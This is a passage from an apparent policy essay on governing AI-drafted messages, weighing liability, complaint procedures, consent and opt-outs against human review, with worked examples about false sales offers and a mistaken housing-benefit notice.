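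Liability can partly replace a test for nominal review, without requiring a definition of it. Suppose a company had to pay $500 for every false offer it sent, and 200 of its 10,000 draft messages contained one. A reviewer who caught 24% of them would leave the company owing $76,000, while one who caught 96% would leave it owing $4,000. Reading all 10,000 messages would take about 28 hours. The company would have a strong reason to find out which kind of reviewer it had, and it could use software instead if the software caught more errors than either.

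But people have to notice a harm and complain before anyone is held responsible for it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns against judging a complaints procedure by the number of cases it receives, because people may not know how to file a complaint or may fear the consequences. For example, someone who owes money to the company that keeps calling her has reason to fear complaining.

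Consent and a working opt-out are still better safeguards against unwanted contact than a human reviewer, because they let the recipient decide. A law that waived them whenever a worker approved each message would leave the recipient worse off. Requiring human approval for every sales email would mostly lead to people clicking "approve" without reviewing the message.

Consent, AI disclosure and the option to reply STOP do much less for people who need the messages they get. If an agent wrongly tells a man that his housing benefit will end, he isn't protected by having consented to messages or by being told that AI wrote the notice. If he replies STOP, he might also miss the correction. A reviewer with his file open and the power to hold the notice back could prevent the mistake.
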